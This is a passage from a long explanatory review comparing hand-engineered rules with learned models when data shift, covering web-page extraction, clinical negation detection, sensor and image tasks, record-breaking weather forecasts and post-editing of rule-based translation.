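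New sentence structures are a harder test. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that many methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS depend on extra training data or on unusual designs that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale. COGS has only three kinds of new structure, so a high average can hide complete failure on them, and its successor, SLOG, adds 17 more. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), SLOG's training sentences contain no relative clauses or questions with words like "what", so a parser trained only on these sentences first encounters both in the test. Large language models have already been trained on many examples of both, so for them SLOG is closer to a test of learning a new notation than of handling new grammar.

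The tests on new domains favour hand-built grammars over parsers trained on one newspaper collection, but only moderately, because Malt was steady in Dutch and there were missing sentences in English. For new sentence structures, the evidence strongly favours a built-in way of combining meanings over networks trained on narrow data, although the parsers that succeeded had learned almost everything else. No one seems to have tested Alpino or the English Resource Grammar against a current language model on unfamiliar text, so we don't know how a hand-written grammar would compare.

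## Extracting information from documents with a new format or source

A new type of text still follows the grammar of its language, which changes slowly. Web pages are less stable because their owners can redesign them at any time. After a redesign, a program that collects prices from a page may return nothing or the wrong data.

Suppose a program collects book prices from an online shop. One version uses a position rule, which takes whatever follows the colon on line 3. Another uses a label rule, which takes whatever follows "Price:". The shop then adds customer ratings and moves the price down the page:

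| Line | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Green Cats | The Green Cats |
| 2 | Author: A. Ruiz | Rating: 4.5 |
| 3 | Price: £12 | Author: A. Ruiz |
| 4 | Pages: 310 | Pages: 310 |
| 5 | | Price: £12 |

Both rules return £12 on the old page. On the new page, the position rule returns "A. Ruiz" and the label rule still returns £12. The label rule would also fail if the shop replaced "Price:" with "Now only:".

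In practice, extraction rules work on the page's HTML, in which elements sit inside one another like folders. A rule locates an element by its path, such as the first link in the fourth block. Adding one block near the top can change the path to everything below it, even if visitors barely notice the new block.

### How long extraction rules last

Many sites use scripts to fill one template with different data, so a single extraction rule can work on thousands of pages. When the template changes, the rule can break on all of them. In *Robust web extraction*, Dalvi, Bohannon and Sha (2009) used old copies of pages to model how page code changes, for example when elements are deleted, and used the model to choose rules that were more likely to keep working.

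In *Robust and Noise Resistant Wrapper Induction*, Furche, Guo and colleagues (2016) tested learned rules for extracting directors' names from IMDb film pages, using copies of the pages about two months apart. A rule learned from one copy still worked on the next in 86% of cases. If each two-month period carried the same independent risk of failure, only about 40% of the rules (0.86⁶) would last a year.

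What a rule refers to can matter even more. Gregg (2008), in *Exploring Information Extraction Resilience*, wrote rules for eBay auction pages in 2003 and ran the same rules again in 2004 and 2007. One set used only positions. Another used labels and the form of the data, so the number of bids was a whole number after "History:" or "# of Bids:". These are the shares of data items that each set extracted correctly:

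| Year | Position rules | Label rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| 2004 | 75.9% | 98.2% |
| 2007 | 14.3% | 98.6% |

During this time, eBay changed its layout more than 20 times, and nine of those changes seriously damaged the position rules. The label rules even improved slightly after 2004, because eBay introduced a standard format for shipping charges that used words already in the rules. Their main weakness was the auction title, which had no label. The comparison covers only one site, but both sets of rules were hand-written and started with nearly equal accuracy, so neither factor can explain the difference.

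Furche and colleagues compared hand-written rules with learned ones on a much wider range of sites. Experts wrote rules for about 100 extraction tasks, half of them for a single item, such as a search box, and half for a list. For each task, a program also learned a rule from one page on which the right items were marked. The researchers then tested both rules on archived copies of the page at 20-day intervals from 2008 to 2013:

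| Outcome | Single items | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules lasted the full six years | 4 | 6 |
| The site removed the item or list | 24 | 21 |
| The archived copy was faulty | 7 | 10 |
| Both rules broke at the same time | 7 | 10 |
| The learned rule lasted longer | 7 | 0 |
| The hand-written rule lasted longer | 2 | 3 |

The learned rules lasted about as long as the experts' rules, although the experts had repaired some of theirs after seeing them break. But the program's designers had set penalties that favored an element's internal name over its position, so the program did not learn on its own which features last. On average, the learned rules kept working through about four changes in the exact path to their target, any of which would have broken a rule based only on position.

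When both rules for an item broke at once, it was often because the site had renamed an element, for example from "searchInputArea" to "searchArea". Visitors never see such names, so a site can change them freely. Furche and colleagues concluded that visible text was probably a safer guide. But position was not always the worst choice. On Salesforce's site, a learned rule that took the last text box on the page worked throughout, while the expert's rule relied on an internal name and broke after a year and a half.

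Some extractors rely on general patterns in web design instead of rules for particular sites. For example, they may assume that an article's main text has many words and few links. Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2015), in *Web Content Extraction*, tested ten such extractors on pages from ten news sites, dating from 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015. These extractors also got worse on pages newer than themselves, although researchers had thought redesigns would not affect them. By 2015, many pages used scripts to load their text after opening, but the extractors read only the original file. On *New York Times* articles, the last word many of the extractors found was usually "loading...".

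### Language models as extractors

A language model can read each page afresh, so it needs no site-specific rule that could break. In *NEXT-EVAL* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the repeated records, such as product listings, on 164 varied web pages. It reached an F1 score of 96% when the researchers gave it each piece of text together with its path. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds:

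F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An extractor that returns only correct prices but misses half of them therefore scores 67%, not 75%. Gemini's score may be slightly too high, because the annotators started from suggestions made by language models. The test also did not follow the same pages over time.

Reading every page with a language model is also slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have the model write an extraction rule from one page, which ordinary software then applies to the rest. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWeb-IE*, tested this method on pages from the early 2010s and on the same pages in November 2025. They kept only pages on which the wanted information had not changed. These are the F1 scores for four ways of writing the rules:

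| Method | GPT-4o, old pages | GPT-4o, 2025 pages | Qwen-2.5-72B, old pages | Qwen-2.5-72B, 2025 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt from the code | 82.6% | 69.0% | 73.3% | 56.3% |
| Repeated correction | 90.7% | 73.9% | 76.7% | 58.8% |
| Correction and simplified code | 92.7% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| Screenshots first, then code | 94.5% | 86.4% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

These methods generate their rules from a page in the set on which they are tested. The drop therefore shows that the models were worse at writing rules for newer pages, which is a different problem from the breakage on eBay. The method that began with screenshots lost 8 to 9 points, and the others lost 14 to 18. This would be expected if a page's appearance changes less than its code, although the screenshot method also differed in other ways.

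On a separate set of live websites, the best combination of model and method scored 49%, while people who wrote their own extraction programs scored 87% on a sample of the tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap is probably much smaller for newer models.

Newer models can also repair rules. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude 4.5 wrote programs to collect daily information such as weather and concert listings. It produced a program in 71% of attempts, and 96% of those programs passed a manual check. The system is also designed to repair programs when a website's structure changes. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a browser extension whose language model finds the right page elements again after a redesign. It succeeded on copies of the social network Bluesky from 2023 and 2026, but LinkedIn's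 page was too long for the model to process. If such repairs become routine, how long a rule lasts will matter less than whether anyone notices that it has broken. This may be harder to notice when a rule returns the wrong data, such as an author's name stored as a price, than when it returns nothing.

### Finding "no" in clinical notes

Hospitals also extract information, such as which diseases a patient has, from free text. A program that only searches for "haemorrhage" will wrongly count a patient whose report says "no haemorrhage". NegEx, a widely used set of rules from 2001, handles this with lists of phrases. Some phrases, such as "no" or "denies", negate a finding that follows them, and others, such as "was ruled out", negate a finding that comes before them. Another list has phrases that only look like negations, such as "no increase".

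The original version applied each negating phrase only to a limited number of nearby words. With a limit of five words, "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing" rules out coughing and rales (crackling sounds in the lungs) but not wheezing, which is the sixth word after "no". A later version, ConText, extended this range to the whole sentence.

NegEx's rules work better on some types of clinical text than on others. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, earlier tests found that 84.5% of the findings NegEx marked as negated in discharge summaries were actually negated. The average was 97% across ten other types of clinical text, but the figure for pathology reports ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section.

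*Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared NegEx with a trained classifier on four collections of medical text. The NegEx Test Set came from the same Pittsburgh medical centre as the reports used to develop NegEx's rules. SHARP contained radiology and breast cancer notes from two other institutions, i2b2 contained mostly discharge summaries from three institutions, and MiPACQ mixed clinical notes with medical articles and doctors' questions. The classifier learned weights for hand-engineered features such as nearby words, an expert's list of negation words, and grammatical links between "no" and the finding.

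NegEx had an F1 score of 95.3% on its own test set. These are the F1 scores on the other three collections, with averages calculated from the published scores:

| System | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unchanged | 62.3% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Classifier trained on one other collection (average) | 68.7% | 81.5% | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| Classifier trained on the three other collections | 79.0% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
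| Classifier trained on the same collection | 93.5% | 93.6% | 73.6% | 86.9% |

The rules and a classifier trained on one collection did about equally well on unfamiliar text. Training on several sources helped on average, but training on the right source helped more. The amount of training text mattered less. When Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on growing portions of i2b2, its scores on the other collections stopped improving after about 20% of the data, although its score on i2b2 kept rising.

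More varied training data did not always help either. A classifier trained only on i2b2 matched the rules on their own benchmark, the NegEx Test Set, with a score of 95.4%. Adding SHARP and MiPACQ to its training data lowered the score to 69.9%.

These drops are surprising, because a nearby "no" was among the strongest signs of negation in all four collections. Part of the reason may be that the annotators followed different conventions. In i2b2, "afebrile" (without fever) counts as a negated finding, but in the other collections it does not, because it has no separate negating word. A system can therefore interpret a note correctly and still be marked wrong. Wu and colleagues examined several such differences and found that none fully explained the results.

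### From Edinburgh to Tayside

Sykes, Grivas and colleagues (2021) largely avoided this problem in *Comparison of Rule-based and Neural Network Models for Negation Detection* by annotating reports from two sources with the same scheme. They developed their systems on 364 brain scan reports from the Edinburgh Stroke Study, then tested them on 266 more from that study and 700 routine reports from NHS Tayside, another part of Scotland's health service.

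Their own rules, EdIE-R-Neg, use grammar to decide how far a negation reaches. In "No acute haemorrhage, masses or extra-axial collections", the "no" applies to the whole list. The verb matters too: an infarct that "cannot be detected" counts as negated, but a haematoma that "has not increased in size" does not. The team compared these rules with two ready-made rule systems and two small neural networks, which had no pretraining:

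| System | Edinburgh F1 | Tayside F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdIE-R-Neg (custom rules) | 97.9% | 98.5% | +0.6 |
| pyConText (ready-made rules) | 92.9% | 93.2% | +0.3 |
| NegBio (ready-made rules) | 88.3% | 89.2% | +0.9 |
| Recurrent network | 97.1% | 96.9% | −0.2 |
| Feedforward network | 97.3% | 96.2% | −1.1 |

All three rule systems did slightly better on the new source, and both networks did slightly worse, though the recurrent network's drop is small enough to be chance. Both networks marked too many Tayside findings as negated, perhaps because they had learned how often certain kinds of finding were negated in the stroke study. Adding Tayside reports to the training data raised the recurrent network's score to 97.7%, still below that of the custom rules.

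The task was unusually easy for rules. In the Edinburgh development reports, "no" appeared within the 15 words before a negated term 97% of the time. The disease names were also already marked, so the systems only had to decide whether each was negated. Even so, the ready-made rules scored 5 to 10 points below the custom ones in Edinburgh. Part of that gap probably came from the annotators' local convention of treating uncertain findings as negated.

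### Pretrained models on clinical notes

In more recent studies, pretrained models have done better than ready-made rules. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) compared medspaCy, a rule-based system, with CAN-BERT, a pretrained model adapted to clinical negation, on 984 reports from a large American health system. Both found nearly 80% of the 387 negated terms. But only 36% of the terms that medspaCy marked as negated were actually negated, compared with 77% for CAN-BERT. MedspaCy therefore wrongly marked roughly 560 terms as negated, and CAN-BERT roughly 90.

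*Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* compares rules with RobBERT, a pretrained Dutch relative of BERT, on several kinds of record. The rules scored 93% on radiology reports but only 73% on general practitioners' notes, while RobBERT scored 96% and 93%. RobBERT's scores therefore varied much less between kinds of record, but the comparison did not test it on records from a hospital absent from its training data.

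Pretrained models still need local data. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* warns against using NegBERT, another pretrained model, on new reports without further training. Labelling reports for that training takes work, and *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* mentions that its team's previous system needed 6,000 annotated radiology reports. A general language model can instead take a hospital's conventions as written instructions, which should make it easier to move to a new hospital. However, few studies seem to compare current general models with hand-written rules across several hospitals.

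### Who depends on the regularity

A radiologist's "no" is more stable than eBay's layout mainly because of who would suffer if each changed. Moving a price to another part of the page barely affects the shop's customers, and renaming an element in the code doesn't affect them at all. Removing the word "Price" could confuse them, so labels tend to last longer. A radiologist who invented a new way of saying "no haemorrhage" would put patients at risk, because other doctors have to understand the report quickly. Hospitals still differ in how they express doubt, which abbreviations they use and what their annotators count as negated, so rules that worked well in one hospital can fail on these points in another.

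A developer can often judge a rule's fit before writing it by asking who else relies on the pattern it uses, which makes fit more useful than an explanation found afterwards. For web pages, the evidence fairly strongly supports the view that whether a rule is hand-written or learned explains little about how long it lasts. Hand-written rules were both the most and the least durable on eBay, and learned rules lasted about as long as experts' rules elsewhere. The clinical evidence is more mixed. It slightly favours carefully built local rules over small networks trained on one source, and moderately favours pretrained models over ready-made rules.

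## Sensor data, images and weather outside the training range

Some regularities in measured data are physical and stay the same, unlike the conventions that extraction rules rely on, which web designers and radiologists can change. For example, the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 12 to 15 knots nearly doubles it on any ocean. If hand-built knowledge transfers well anywhere, it should do so where it describes physical regularities like this one.

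A physics-based weather model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from today's using equations of motion and heat. The model is hand-engineered because people chose the equations, but it is not a rule system in the narrow sense, because it has no dictionary or list of cases that a new input could fall outside. Its equations produce a result even for a temperature that nobody has recorded. Other hand-designed methods contain less physics, and many have settings that people tune on data.

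### Ship power in strong winds

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compared models that predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draught, the weather and the time since its last cleaning. Sensors on one ship took a reading every minute for four years. The models were trained on about 530,000 readings in winds of up to 19 knots. The hardest test used the most recent readings, in winds of 19 to 40 knots, when more marine growth on the hull added drag.

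The hand-designed model, called "symbolic", came from DeepSea, a shipping software company whose staff helped write the paper. It is actually a neural network with known relationships built in, such as the cube law. It learned from the same data as the other models, which were three kinds of small neural network without built-in physics. Each model was an ensemble of ten networks.

Real readings cannot show whether a model has separated the effects of speed and weather, because ships rarely go fast in storms. Malinin and colleagues therefore used a detailed physics model to calculate the power for 2.5 million random combinations of conditions, including high speed in severe weather. For this test, the contenders learned from the ship's real conditions paired with power figures from the same physics model. These are the errors in kilowatts (root mean square):

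| Ensemble | Real, familiar conditions | Real, later and windier | Simulated, familiar conditions | Simulated, random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (three kinds) | 1,243–1,264 | 1,895–1,928 | 1,069–1,076 | 1,427–1,498 |
| Symbolic | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,204 |

On the real readings, the symbolic model performed worst both before and after the shift, and its error grew by 68%, compared with 52–54% for the others. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to its limited flexibility. Its error grew less than the neural ensembles' only on the simulated combinations, where it was 8% higher than in familiar conditions, compared with 33–40% higher for the ensembles.

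The simulated test probably favors the symbolic model, because a physics model produced the answers and the symbolic model had some of the same physics built in. Hand-written rules would have a similar advantage on SCAN's artificial commands. Even in the simulation, the symbolic model's lead depends on the measure. Its average percentage error on the random combinations was 27%, compared with 21–23% for the neural ensembles, presumably because it did worse when the ship needed little power.

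An ensemble's members tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement can also be used to warn users about doubtful predictions. To test these warnings, Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining squared error as the share replaced rose from none to all. On this measure, two of the three neural ensembles slightly beat the symbolic one even on the random combinations, and all three beat it easily on the real readings. But scoring the warnings this way assumes that someone can supply the right answer whenever the model is unsure. Malinin and colleagues admit it is unclear how a route-planning program would use the warnings.

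### Recognising activities from a new sensor

Phones and fitness trackers use an accelerometer to detect whether the user is walking, running, sitting, standing or on the stairs. In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) tested both approaches to this task on five public datasets, whose volunteers wore different devices on different parts of the body.

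The feature-engineered approach used a software library to calculate 192 quantities from each five-second stretch of data, such as how much the acceleration varies. A simple classifier then learned a weight for each. The learned approach used convolutional networks, which find their own patterns in the signal. Bento and colleagues tested both on randomly held-out data, on new people from the same dataset, and on a new dataset after training on either the four others or only one. These are the average F1 scores:

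| Method | Same source | New people | New dataset, trained on four | New dataset, trained on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed features, logistic regression | 90.5% | 87.1% | 71.9% | 51.0% |
| Designed features, small network | 92.9% | 87.1% | 70.1% | 51.5% |
| Basic convolutional network | 92.1% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 48.3% |
| Residual convolutional network | 92.5% | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.6% |

The designed features lost less accuracy under every shift, although scores varied by several points between datasets. Starting accuracy does not explain the smaller loss, since accuracy started almost level in the second and fourth rows. Bento and colleagues explain it with the usual argument for hand-built knowledge, that a network may learn accidental patterns. Giving the networks the designed features as an extra input helped with new people but hardly at all with new datasets.

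The designed features outscored the networks by only 3 to 5 points on new datasets, whereas training on four datasets instead of one raised every method's score by 19 to 21 points. All five datasets together contain only about 60 hours of recordings, and none of the networks was pretrained. The study is therefore good evidence against small networks trained on narrow data, but it doesn't test whether broad training makes a model robust.

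Bento's result has held up after at least one attempt to improve the networks. *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition* tested training techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental patterns. The techniques improved the networks, but designed features still had the advantage, according to an editorial, *Human Activity Recognition, Monitoring, and Analysis*.

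### Removing noise from real photographs

Photographs taken in poor light are grainy, and for years researchers tested programs for removing the grain on artificial noise. They took a clean picture and added a random number to each pixel, drawn from the same bell curve everywhere in the picture. Real noise is different because light arrives in random bursts of photons, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, approximate it as:

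noise variance = β₁ × brightness + β₂

The constants depend mainly on the camera and its sensitivity setting. Plötz and Roth photographed 50 scenes with four cameras, once at high sensitivity and once at low sensitivity with a longer exposure. The low-sensitivity picture has very little noise, so after some corrections it can serve as the reference for the high-sensitivity one.

The designed method was BM3D, from 2007. It looks for patches of the picture that resemble one another, stacks them and suppresses whatever the similar patches do not share. It needs an estimate of the noise level but no training. Its learned rivals, MLP and TNRD, were networks trained on artificial noise. The scores below are in decibels, on a scale where 3 more decibels mean about half the squared error:

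| Data given to the method | No denoising | BM3D | MLP | TNRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 39.4 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Raw data after evening out the noise | 39.4 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Finished colour picture | 30.0 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 |

BM3D beat both networks throughout these tests, although earlier tests on artificial noise had suggested that newer methods were better. On finished pictures, TNRD was no better than leaving the noise in. *RENOIR* (2014) had already found BM3D ahead of several learned methods on real photographs from three cameras.

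The middle row of the table helps to explain why. Before denoising, Plötz and Roth applied a transformation that makes the noise about equally strong in bright and dark areas, as it was in the networks' training data. This cut BM3D's lead over MLP from 3.9 decibels to 1.4. The real noise was also weaker than any in MLP's training data. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, its typical size was under 3, while the weakest training noise was 10.

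NCSR, another method that needs no training photographs, scored only 42.9 on raw data, about the same as MLP, so being designed by hand was not what protected BM3D. NCSR had relied as heavily as MLP on a wrong assumption about the noise, and after the transformation it rose to 47.1, level with BM3D. *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017), however, describes a network trained only on artificial noise that still scored higher than BM3D on Plötz and Roth's photographs.

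Networks improved greatly once researchers trained them on realistic noise. *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs* (2018) presents CBDNet, which was trained on artificial noise that imitates a camera's and on real pairs of noisy and clean pictures. On finished pictures, it scored 38.1 decibels, compared with 34.5 for BM3D. When trained on the artificial noise alone, it scored 37.6. *Identity Enhanced Residual Image Denoising* (2020) lists a score of 32.4 for DnCNN, a network trained on the older kind of artificial noise.

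CBDNet's lead over BM3D is smaller when BM3D runs on data that suit it. BM3D scored about 38.0 decibels, almost the same as CBDNet, when Plötz and Roth ran it on raw data with the noise level evened out and then produced the finished picture. But networks soon moved further ahead. *Path-Restore* (2019) reports a gain of nearly 1 decibel over CBDNet with the same training data. BM3D's victory in 2017 is therefore best explained by the competing networks having been trained on the wrong noise.

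### Scanning a different part of the body

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow, so scanners often take only some of the measurements that a full image requires, and software fills in the rest. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared methods for reconstructing images from about a quarter of the usual measurements.

The traditional method looks for the image that minimises:

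mismatch with the measurements + λ × total size of the wavelet coefficients

Wavelets are small patterns of different sizes and positions that add up to the image. A real scan usually needs only a few strong ones, while the false ripples caused by missing measurements need many weak ones, so the second term favours images without ripples. People designed this formula, but they choose λ by trying values on sample images. The learned methods were U-Net and VarNet, networks trained on pairs of partial measurements and full images. A third kind of method, ConvDecoder, relies on a network's structure instead of training data and fits a new network to each scan.

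Darestani and colleagues tested all of them under three shifts. The first was from one collection of knee scans to another with thinner slices and more noise. The second was from knees to brains and the reverse. For the third, they used a separate network to pick the hardest tenth of 995 knee images. Under every shift, all the methods lost a similar amount of image quality, and the best method before the shift usually stayed the best. The models tested on ImageNet's second set of photographs behaved in much the same way.

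This result is surprising because the traditional method takes only a few settings from the original data. Part of the explanation may be that the new images were harder. The second set of knee scans was noisier, and the hardest knee images seem to contain more fine detail, which the missing measurements would have captured. Even a method built for those images might have scored lower on them.

Other results in the study suggest that average quality hides some differences. VarNet was particularly sensitive to changes in measurement resolution, which Darestani and colleagues corrected by hand before comparing the methods. A hospital that did not notice the problem would get much worse images. On some brain scans, both trained networks also left ripples that they had learned to remove from knee scans. The traditional method left ripples with or without a shift.

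Small abnormalities matter most to a doctor. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, all three networks reproduced the marked areas more accurately than the traditional method. VarNet was the most accurate, followed by U-Net and ConvDecoder. These images came from the original collection, so they do not show how well each method would preserve a small tear or tumour after a shift.

### Record-breaking weather

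The strongest recent claim for hand-built knowledge comes from weather forecasting. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. The work appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

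The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, learned from a reconstruction of past weather beginning in 1979, without physics equations. Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land into a grid and counted a record wherever a value in 2020 was more extreme than any value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places on the same day.

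Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an implicit cap. A model that could never forecast more than an old record of 38 °C would be 1 degree too low on a 39 °C day and 4 degrees too low on a 42 °C day.

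Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair because the two kinds of forecast have different aims. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which means predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 39 °C. When the record is 40 °C, the model will therefore not predict a new one, even if it has the chances exactly right. HRES is a single simulation of what could happen, so it can predict 42 °C.

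One detail in Zhang's study supports this reply. HRES also beat a version of GraphCast that its developers had trained further on data from 2016 to 2021. Those data included the 2020 records, so a failure to go beyond its training data cannot fully explain why GraphCast did worse on them.

Wessel and colleagues also note that on record days in 2022, HRES was usually closer to the truth than the average of the European Centre's own ensemble, 50 simulations that use much the same physics. HRES was warmer than that average in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to averaging, but a random simulation from the ensemble would be above its average only about half the time. HRES must have had another advantage, probably its finer grid.

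### Comparing the full range of forecasts

To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared the physics ensemble with WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, two AI systems that also produce many possible outcomes. They tested heat over land in 2022, again counting records relative to 1979–2017. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction learned from its forecasts for 2018 and 2019.

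They scored the forecast probability of a record, *p*, with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record was broken and 0.09 if it was not.

| Forecast | Records hotter than every simulated outcome | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
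|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% |

In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics simulations had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI systems of this kind to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data, but that expectation seems to have been wrong for heat.

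The main doubt about the reply is what to count as the true temperature. Weather services combine measurements with a physics model to estimate the weather everywhere, and two of these estimates for 2022 disagree about which temperatures were records. One contains 795,818 records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI systems clearly did better when scored against the first estimate, which resembles their later training data. Against the second, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

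The AI systems also did better than the physics ensemble when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin than in the table. They entirely missed 50–52% of the record temperatures at those stations, compared with 62–63% for the ensemble. The ensemble has since moved to a finer grid. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it doesn't show how AI systems would do on record winds or rainfall.

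Record-breaking local weather may also be an easier test than it seems, because heat that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the AI models were trained on data from both. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Heat beyond anything recorded in a comparable place would be a harder test.

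### Which assumptions still held

The weather model's assumptions held up best under the shift, because record heat obeys the same physics as ordinary heat. HRES could therefore forecast values that the AI models smoothed away by averaging. Although its equations were true, the physics ensemble was no better than the AI ensembles, because its simulations were too similar to one another near the ground. This made it overconfident on ordinary days as well as record ones, so the shift was not the cause. The ship's cube law presumably held in strong winds too, but the symbolic model was too rigid to capture everything else that affected the engine.

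In activity recognition, the assumptions behind the designed features held only partly. Running shakes a sensor more than sitting does, whoever wears it, but the same movement gives different readings at the wrist and the ankle. The designed features still performed slightly better than the learned ones, but their performance fell a great deal. BM3D's assumption that pictures contain similar patches held for real photographs, but its assumption that noise is equally strong across the image failed until Plötz and Roth evened the noise out. The traditional MRI method had no obvious protection against changes in the data, because scans with fine detail need more wavelets than it assumes and a λ chosen for knees may not suit brains.

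These results moderately favour the view that how well a method handles a change depends little on whether it was hand-engineered or learned, and more on whether its assumptions or training data covered the change. The activity recognition results give some support to hand-built knowledge over small networks trained on narrow data. The results for realistic noise and record heat favour learning from suitable data, although neither isolates the effect of the training data's breadth.

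## Combining rules with learned models

In the study of record heat, the physics ensemble improved a great deal after researchers added a simple statistical correction learned from two years of old forecasts. In 2007, translation researchers tried a similar correction on the output of a rule-based translator. If rules and learned models fail on different inputs, a combination should lose less accuracy than either one when the data change. Researchers can also remove one part of a combination and measure the drop in accuracy, which helps show what that part contributes.

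### Learning to correct a rule-based translator

Canada's Job Bank website published over a million job advertisements a year, all of which had to appear in English and French. When the site could not reuse a translation from an earlier advertisement, a commercial rule-based system produced one, and up to 20 people corrected the system's output. They repeatedly corrected the same mistakes because the system always translated a given phrase the same way.

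Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007), in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, trained a phrase-based system on pairs of raw and corrected translations. When the original is in English, this post-editor turns the rule-based system's French into better French and never receives the English. Simard and colleagues measured the remaining work with the translation edit rate:

edit rate = edits needed / words in the reference translation

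An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a sequence of words. The table gives the edit rate first, for which lower is better, and then BLEU:

| System | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 53.5% / 32.9 | 59.3% / 31.2 |
| Statistical, trained on advertisements | 53.7% / 36.0 | 43.9% / 41.0 |
| Rule-based with post-editor | 47.3% / 41.6 | 41.0% / 44.9 |
| Statistical, trained on parliamentary text | 76.9% / 13.0 | 80.1% / 14.0 |
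| The same, with post-editor | 64.6% / 26.2 | 57.7% / 28.6 |

The rule-based system with a post-editor did best in both directions, although the post-editor was trained on at most about half a million words. The statistical system trained on more than 85 million words of Canadian parliamentary text did far worse than the rule-based one.

That comparison is weaker support for hand-built knowledge than it looks, because it favours the rule-based system in two ways. The reference translations are corrected versions of the system's own output, so they share much of its wording. The system also seems to have used dictionaries made for job advertisements, since its edit rates match those that Isabelle, Goutte and Simard (2007), in *Domain adaptation of MT systems through automatic post-editing*, report for it with such dictionaries. Without them, they report an edit rate over the whole collection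 of 62.6% into French and 70.0% into English, which is still better than the parliamentary system's result, but by a much smaller margin.

Isabelle and colleagues also found that the post-editor made the special dictionaries almost unnecessary. Without it, the dictionaries lowered the edit rate by about 9 points. With it, they made a difference of only 0.5 points in one direction and 1.3 in the other. Corrections collected over years, or even a week, can therefore replace much of the work of writing dictionaries.

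The last row of the job-advertisement table matters for the third view. The post-editor also doubled the BLEU score of the parliamentary system, which contains no grammar rules. But when Simard and colleagues trained a statistical translator and its post-editor on the same advertisements, the post-editor added almost nothing. Combining two systems helped when they had different information, whether or not one of them used rules.

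### Better words, same grammar

In *Statistical Post-Editing on SYSTRAN's Rule-Based Translation System* (2007), Dugast, Senellart and Koehn examined what a post-editor changes. They went through 100 sentences that Systran had translated from English into French and classified every change as an improvement, a degradation or neither:

| Type of change | Improvements | Degradations |
|---|---|---|
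| Choice of term, same meaning | 59 | 7 |
| Set phrases | 15 | 1 |
| Word changes that alter the meaning | 15 | 24 |
| Articles and other determiners | 20 | 3 |
| Verb tense | 2 | 8 |
| Gender | 2 | 8 |
| All changes, including other types | 145 | 79 |

A typical improvement replaced "politiciens" with the more usual "hommes politiques". The worst changes made correct translations wrong. For example, Systran had translated "Despite occasional grumbles" clumsily but understandably, and the post-editor changed it to "En dépit des maux économiser", roughly "Despite the ills to save".

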